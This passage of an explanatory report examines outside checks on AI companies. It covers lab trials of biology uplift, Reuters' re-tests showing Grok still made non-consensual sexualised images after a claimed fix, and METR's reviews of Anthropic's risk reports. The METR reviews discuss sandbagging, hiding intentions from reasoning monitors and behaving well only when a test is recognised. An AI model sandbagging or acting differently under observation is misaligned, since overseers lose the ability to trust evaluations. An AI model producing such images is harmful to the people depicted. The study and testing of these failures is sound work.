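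STREAM would have required the expert scores that OpenAI left out in September 2024, but it can't make a poor test informative. It also would not have prevented the argument over GPT-4, because it does not cover experiments with human participants.

### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with biological and similar weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold in its safety framework, but could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High for biological risk as a precaution, though it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

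This reversed the reasoning that Righetti had criticised. OpenAI had chosen the lower rating in 2024 because it had no proof that its model could help a novice, whereas both companies took stronger precautions in 2025 because they had no proof that their models were safe.

Outside work supplied some of the evidence. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from SecureBio's virology test, as Reed and colleagues note. But a company that uses an outsider's test hasn't named the outsider's findings as the reason for its decision. The companies also had similar results of their own. OpenAI had reported in December 2024 that o1 was well ahead of GPT-4o on several laboratory tests. It is therefore *possible* that outside reviewers influenced both decisions. The case is somewhat stronger for SecureBio than for Righetti or Marcus, because Anthropic used SecureBio's test.

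### Two trials in real laboratories

Los Alamos published a small laboratory experiment in December 2025, 15 months after OpenAI mentioned its plans for tests there. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a routine, harmless task to ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with the o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

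Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26 per cent of the time. Staff helped people who got stuck, which would tend to reduce the difference between the groups. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the other group, but its own description adds up to two.

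Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and acknowledged that it was too small to produce a statistically significant result. They argued that researchers should record in detail where people get stuck and how a chatbot helps, rather than rely on significance tests. For example, they observed that in early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

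*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

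Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had named this as their main measure before the trial began, so they could not have chosen it to suit the result. Righetti, one of the two senior researchers, had doubted that OpenAI could rule out help for novices, which makes a result that favoured OpenAI's view more credible.

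Other results slightly favoured the group with AI. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. It resembles the pooled comparison that Marcus wanted in 2024, but this time the pooled result was also compatible with no effect.

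Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant at the 5 per cent level. But Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks, and the difference would no longer be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. Anyone who thinks OpenAI should have corrected its results in 2024 therefore has reason to give this result little weight.

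Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials.

OpenAI was probably right in 2024 that o1-preview could not replace hands-on skill, since better models gave novices little measurable help a year later. But at the time it did not have the evidence to say so with such confidence.

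### Why the trials don't settle the risk in 2026

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the most important outcome, completing the core sequence. The 95 per cent interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the number of novices who finished, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. The Los Alamos pilot could have detected only an enormous effect.

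Both trials also used models that are now old, a problem for any trial that takes months to run and analyse. Scores on SecureBio's test rose from 35 per cent for o1 to 44 per cent for o3 in about four months. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

Neither trial included trained biologists, for whom OpenAI had measured the larger gain in 2024. A biologist who already has the manual skills may need only written advice, which the models are good at giving. The result for novices is therefore little evidence of how much the models would help experts, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of this kind with experts.

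The task in the larger trial was in some ways easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, participants did not have to hide their work, and the models had no filters. Five people also completed the core sequence without AI, so the skills are hard to learn, but a determined beginner with good equipment can learn them.

Developers still rely mostly on written tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results on the 107 text-only questions in the virology test, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent. The report places Beam among the highest-scoring models, but cautions that the test measures knowledge of virology, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

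## Grok and sexualised images: checking a claimed fix

The harm from Grok was public, unlike the danger that the biology tests tried to measure, which nobody had seen. The dispute was over whether the company had stopped it. In January 2026 the social network X announced that its chatbot would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Outside checks found that the flood of such images on X had largely ended. But Grok still made them in private, even after users told it that the person had not agreed.

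Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. People could post a request to Grok's X account, which replied publicly, or use a chat window on X or on Grok's own app and website.

### From the editing feature to the promised fix

In August 2025, xAI introduced a mode for adult images on Grok's website. By December, X users were increasingly asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) by the European nonprofit AI Forensics. X launched a feature for editing real photographs on 29 December, and on 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in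 the nine days before.

Women who found altered pictures of themselves complained publicly. A post from Grok's account admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The chatbot may have written the post itself, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the admission. Musk put the responsibility on users, writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

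On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit therefore probably cut the number of images sharply, but subscribers could still make them.

X announced the fix on 14 January, saying that nobody, including subscribers, could now get Grok's account to produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised further blocks in places where such images are illegal, without naming the places. The claim about the fix covered Grok's public account, but many people understood it more broadly. heise online's *Analyses*, for example, reported that Musk had promised the function would be switched off completely.

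### How a sample becomes a total

Grok's account replied in public, so outsiders could count its images without X's help. The best-known count came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit. The Center was not neutral, so its method matters. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study of X, and a court had dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

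The Center drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. It then scaled these counts up to all 4.6 million images and estimated that Grok had produced 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. Both estimates appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

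These totals are less exact than they look. The 95 per cent confidence interval for all sexualised images runs from about 2.97 to 3.03 million, which is narrow because the sample contained so many of them. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, and its interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The intervals cover only random sampling error, and labelling mistakes can matter more. If the software mistook one in 500 sexualised adults for a child, it would add about 26 images to the count of sexualised children in the sample and about 6,000 to the estimated total. Checking the images by hand can catch such errors, but people often can't tell whether someone in a picture is 17 or 19.

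The definition of a sexualised image made an even bigger difference. The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, checked some of the results by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised images of women.

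AI Forensics had published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images and used a Google model to judge whether they showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. The table compares the three analyses.

| Analysis | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share (%) | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
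| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53 | none given |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41 | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65 | 3.0 million |

The two totals differ by 1.2 million, about 40 times the Center's sampling margin of error. Both can be right, because they measure different things.

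Bouchaud was right not to give a total. He had not filtered his collection by content, but he warned that it was not exhaustive and that his conclusions applied only to it. Most of the period he studied also came before the surge. A manual check of 100 images supported the software's figures, but a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

His figures for children also show how uncertain the Center's estimate is. Among the images of people who seemed to be 18 or younger, he found 30 of girls and young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 per cent of his collection, compared with the Center's 0.5 per cent. At Bouchaud's rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of this kind, not 23,000. The difference may arise because the dates and definitions differed, but it is much wider than the confidence interval suggests.

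None of these figures counts crimes or victims. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and one person may appear in many images. The Center did not say how many images were made without the subject's consent, according to an AFP report on LexisNexis. Eleven months later, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote that Grok had generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and it covered sexualised images of people who looked like children, a broader category than the legal definition of such material in many countries.

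Even the lowest of these figures is very large, though, and X did not publish a figure of its own. Neither X nor xAI responded to the New York Times's request for comment.

### Did the fix work?

The fix mostly worked on Grok's public account. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Limiting the feature to subscribers would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the proportion that were sexualised, so X had probably also changed what Grok would draw. The fall came no later than the day of X's announcement. Conger and colleagues reported that in the following week Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

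X was slower to remove what Grok had already posted. Of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample, 29 were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood (2026). If the same proportion held across the Center's estimated total, about 6,700 such images were still on X a day after the company claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation.

Outsiders could not count the images Grok produced in private, so they had to test the tool themselves. A reporter for The Verge tested it with photographs of himself and got intimate images from the app, the website and the chat window on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. X's promise about "the Grok account" therefore did not cover everything Grok did on X.

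The largest re-test was Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, presenting the subjects as people who had not consented. The full text, in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives these results:

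| Reuters tests of Grok | Attempts | Sexualised images produced | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82 |
| 27 and 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67 |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in January's first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had told it that someone would use the pictures to degrade the person. Across both rounds, Grok did not produce a sexualised image 24 times, but it called the request inappropriate only seven times. In the other cases it gave an error, did not answer or drew somebody else, so some of these may have been faults rather than refusals.

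The first round began on the day of the announcement, when the changes might not yet have reached every part of the product. Such a delay could no longer explain the results of the second round, two weeks later. The success rate was lower in that round, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. X and xAI would not say whether they had changed anything between the rounds.

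The reporters chose their requests to probe the safeguard, so ordinary users might not succeed as often. But a few successes are enough to disprove a company's claim that its product no longer does something, and with 29 successes out of 43 requests, the safeguard's failures were not rare. Reuters also put the same or nearly the same requests to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which refused every time. This makes it hard to argue that no company could have prevented the images.

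The re-test contradicted X's broad claim that Grok had stopped producing sexualised images. The narrower claim about Grok's public account mostly held up, because the reporters agreed that the account no longer produced such images in the same volume. xAI could have disputed the findings by pointing this out, or by noting that Reuters had not asked for full nudity. Instead, it repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

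### The investigations and what prompted them

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service and took proper steps to keep illegal images from users (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). A company that breaks the Online Safety Act can be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

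Nine months later, in October 2026, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but was still deciding whether X had complied. If it believes X broke the law, it must issue a provisional view and hear X's reply before making a final decision. The investigation had already led X to close a gap that let accounts without an age check see pornography. By then xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had also stopped users in Britain from making, viewing or sharing pornography with the standalone Grok, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

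The European Commission told X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and on 26 January it announced an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. AI Forensics noted that X's published risk assessment had recognised generative AI as a source of risk without naming Grok. The Act covers Grok as part of X but at the time did not cover Grok's own app and website. The investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle called it a stress test for the law.

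Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and does not appear to have announced a result.

The dates suggest that visible harm, more than measurement, prompted most of the official action. French authorities began to investigate on 2 January, before anyone had published a large analysis. Ofcom wrote to X on the day Bouchaud's analysis was published. The same day, a Commission spokesman called Grok's output "illegal" and "appalling", according to Fortune (2026). When Ofcom opened its case, it cited "deeply concerning reports" of the images rather than an estimate of their number. The two large totals were published only on 22 January, after the British and Californian investigations and the Asian blocks had begun. Reuters published its re-test later still, after the Commission had also opened its case.

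Early measurements may still have helped, because they made it difficult to dismiss the complaints as isolated cases. Besides Bouchaud's analysis, the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). It is *possible* that these early counts affected the investigations and X's restrictions, and that the later totals affected the Commission's decision, which came four days after them. The Reuters re-test had *no visible effect* on what X and xAI said. It is a *possible* influence on the later limits in Britain, though an open investigation that could lead to large fines was probably a stronger one.

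### The EU ban

The EU also changed its law. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The EU acted after the international outrage over Grok, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, so the counts are at most a possible influence here too. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce the ban alongside the EU's AI Office, which also has powers over general-purpose models.

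The EU ban covers more than apps built for undressing people. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that a company may not sell an AI system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against such images. Someone will have to decide what counts as "adequate", and in Grok's case the company's own assurance would have been a poor guide. Repeated tests like those at Reuters could provide better evidence.

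Many of these images may still fall outside the ban. The ban covers depictions of a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. The Center and Bouchaud both counted images of people in swimwear, and Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. AI Forensics had argued in January that laws focused on explicit material miss much of the harm. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

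On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that, a day later, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular undressing websites.

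## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews, 2025 to 2026

xAI answered Reuters' findings about Grok with an insult. Anthropic took the opposite approach with METR, giving it private versions of its risk reports and letting it publish criticisms. METR kept agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but it found serious weaknesses in the company's reasons for saying so. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic might already have passed one of its own thresholds when it told the public that it had not.

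METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment from the companies for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. METR also uses tokens for its own research and engineering, so this help has some value to it.

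### October 2025: could Claude hide its intentions?

The first review dealt with sabotage. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that would later contribute to a catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. The argument relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide what it was doing, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

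For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data, and interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

METR agreed with the conclusion but thought that Anthropic might be overconfident about its ability to notice bad intentions. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a developer can search that text for warning signs. Anthropic argued that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write down a simple bad intention, so finding no warning signs would be weak evidence that it had no such intention. METR still considered this unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities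 and people's experience with earlier models.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic argued that a scheming model would gain little from it, because people give a weak model less important work and so fewer chances to do harm. METR pointed out that a model could gain by misleading researchers about how quickly models were improving while it waited for a better opportunity.

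Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, some of them new, and METR thought none serious enough to change the conclusion. METR also examined Anthropic's redactions, which were fairly small, and found them reasonable. But it acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to manipulate the review.

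### March 2026: tests that a model may recognise

METR next reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic used to check whether the model would misbehave. METR feared that Opus 4.6 could sometimes tell it was being tested.

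Suppose a model misbehaves in one ordinary task in 100, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only one test in 1,000, so the testers will underestimate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of ten. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

METR knew of minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had not caught, which was some evidence that the tests were missing things. It recommended that Anthropic investigate the problem more deeply. Five months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that this awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR's review is a *possible* influence on that admission, though the problem was widely known by then.

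Anthropic revised this report too, and METR wrote a separate review of each version. METR recommended reading the first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which describes the report as METR originally received it. Publishing a review of the original is good practice, because readers who see only a verdict on the corrected text can't learn what the company would have published without the review.

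### May 2026: the right conclusion from poor evidence

METR's third review concerned AI that automates research. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Small surveys are weak evidence even without such mistakes. If a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do a colleague's job and all of them say no, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all its researchers who would say yes still runs up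 to about 17 per cent.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed it up before then. A company whose researchers work with very capable AI assistants might develop dangerous models much faster than its safety staff expect, even though people still make the decisions.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. In March, METR had similarly drawn confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence of this kind arrives too late to help a company decide whether to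 release a model, and there is no public record for a model that the company keeps to itself.

Anthropic again planned changes to its public report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the survey and internal tests of the models' research skills. Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated research before its next risk report. That report directly addressed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this, so its review is a *possible* influence on the change of focus.

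### August 2026: a public estimate and a private one

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it. Its best tests in this area were no longer useful because the models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

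The report also answered the question METR had raised in May. Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster. But the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

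METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

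Anthropic's public report understated how likely it was that the company had passed the threshold of 2, even if its estimate of 1.97 was reasonable. The public statement that the speed-up was below 2 matched that estimate and may have been Anthropic's honest best guess. But readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, a difference that matters a great deal with a threshold of 2. The private report shows that Anthropic knew how close it was.

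### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Besides checking the wording, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examine Anthropic's internal data and hold about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and figures for how much code its employees wrote. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so its review was a reanalysis of Anthropic's evidence.

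The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its ratio of 1.9 means that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it.

The unreleased models made a large difference to whether progress appeared to have sped up for good. The Indian Express' account of the report lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its Mythos model had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,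 in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same.) The newer models continued the steeper trend, which made a lasting change look more likely, but an outsider could not have found this out without access to Anthropic's data.

Anthropic had already published some signs of the acceleration. It reported a figure of about 1.7 with a release of its smaller Haiku model, and in September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. METR's estimate was higher than these figures, but not drastically so.

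### How solid is the figure of 1.9?

METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about how to analyse the scores, and these choices mattered. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report the following estimates, which all compare the period after October 2025 with the period before.

| Basis for the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
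| Same index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The second row comes from assuming a different distribution of difficulty across the benchmark tasks. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR could not use the data to choose between them. If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

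METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the third row. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have understated their earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first possibility would make the acceleration look too large. In the example above, if scores had really been rising by 13 points a year before October 2025 instead of 10, a later rise of 19 points would be only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would also make the acceleration look too large.

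Another difficulty is that benchmarks use tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to such tasks. A model may get much better at solving the problems it is given without improving as much at deciding which problems are worth solving, and METR's conclusion covers only the first kind of work.

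METR's overall judgement of "about 2" also rested on evidence other than benchmarks, much of which is not public. Most, but not all, of the team accepted that figure. The range from 1.3 to 3 is an opinion, not a confidence interval, though it is arguably the more honest guide to what METR knew.

### Is AI responsible?

A doubling of progress meets Anthropic's threshold only if automating research plausibly caused much of it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

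METR reached this view largely by ruling out other explanations. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. This reasoning depends on the list of alternatives being complete. Anthropic's employees also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

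In informal polls answered with emoji, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small survey, likewise treated these polls as very loose evidence.

Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, so that it grows with the square root of each. If computing power stayed the same, making researchers four times as productive would double the rate of progress, and making them 12 times as productive would multiply it by about 3.5.

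METR's researchers had already disagreed about this in July. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagreed, which is understandable, since an AI tool that writes twice as many lines to do the same job will appear to double output without getting more done.

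If METR's guess about the cause is right, Anthropic's August statement could still have been literally correct. Suppose progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI's contribution, progress would have run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). The figure would be higher after accounting for the little help AI had also given in the earlier period. The threshold does not require AI to double the rate of progress on its own, so "not yet by a factor of 2" could be true of AI's contribution even after Anthropic had passed the threshold.

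### An estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2

METR's estimate was so close to the threshold that its uncertainty mattered more than the exact figure. The difference between a rate of 1.9 and a rate of 2 is about five weeks of ordinary progress a year, while the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 spans well over a year of ordinary progress. Treating the interval as a spread of likely values around 1.9 gives roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true rate was above 2. This crude calculation ignores every source of error that the interval leaves out.

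With so much uncertainty, a company's rule for handling doubt largely determines when it acts. If Anthropic took precautions only once the data showed that progress had doubled, it would wait until the whole interval lay above 2. For an interval with the same proportions as METR's, that would require a central estimate of about 2.5. If Anthropic instead acted as soon as the data no longer ruled out a doubling, it would act at an estimate of about 1.4. At 1.9, only the second rule would require precautions.

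Anthropic had used the more cautious rule for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In August 2026, it thought research had plausibly passed the factor of 2, but told the public "not yet". The two decisions are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic thought a mistake about biological weapons would be much worse.

The delay matters because Anthropic had planned to have protections in place by the time it reached the threshold. According to Rodriguez, these included making its models harder to steal and monitoring all activity within its own AI development. If the next generation of models arrives in half the usual time, the company has half as long to finish this work.

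METR called the threshold an "early warning", and passing it would not by itself have meant that the models were dangerous. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, which left a significant risk of still faster acceleration. METR was not confident about this either, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

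### What Anthropic did in November

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures (ETV Bharat).

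Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. It warned investors in its prospectus that the threshold for automated research might imminently be met. In an amendment of 10 November, the company said the threshold was met, based on models it expected to have in the future. On 30 November, it announced a 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay in training.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than Anthropic, writing that from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic could apply its policy to expected models without agreeing with her about existing ones. This was a cautious way to decide when precautions should start, but it didn't settle whether the statement in August had been right.

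The amendment came five days after METR's report, so the report plausibly influenced it. A company that sells shares has strong legal reasons not to mislead investors, and Anthropic would have found it awkward to leave the threshold out of its prospectus when an outside group with access to its data had just said that progress had doubled. METR's public estimate also made it much harder to repeat the claim "not yet by a factor of 2".

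But there is good evidence that Anthropic was already moving in this direction. In its private August report, it estimated the speed-up at just below 2. On 12 September, while METR was still doing its work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. McCandlish promised new measures on the day METR published, so Anthropic had presumably started planning them earlier. He also said the company had begun the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

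It is therefore *possible* that METR's report influenced the November decisions. McCandlish acknowledged the findings but did not name them as the reason for the measures. METR more likely affected how soon and how openly Anthropic acted than whether it acted.

His agreement with METR is also weaker evidence than Optum's confirmation that its health score disadvantaged Black patients, because Optum had nothing to gain from that result. Anthropic was about to ask investors for money, and a respected outsider had just reported that its products were improving twice as fast as before. That report could help Anthropic sell shares even though it was bad news about risk.

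### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, from a report of about 100 pages. METR had the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Anthropic's reason was again that the details could help competitors go faster, which it considers dangerous as well as bad for business. McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could give competitors "a roadmap". He accepted the trade-off existed and wrote that Anthropic was still weighing it.

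METR recorded this argument but did not endorse it. According to Brinsa, it acknowledged that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the redactions were worth accepting if the alternative was no report. He suggested that Congress demand the full version and supported journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

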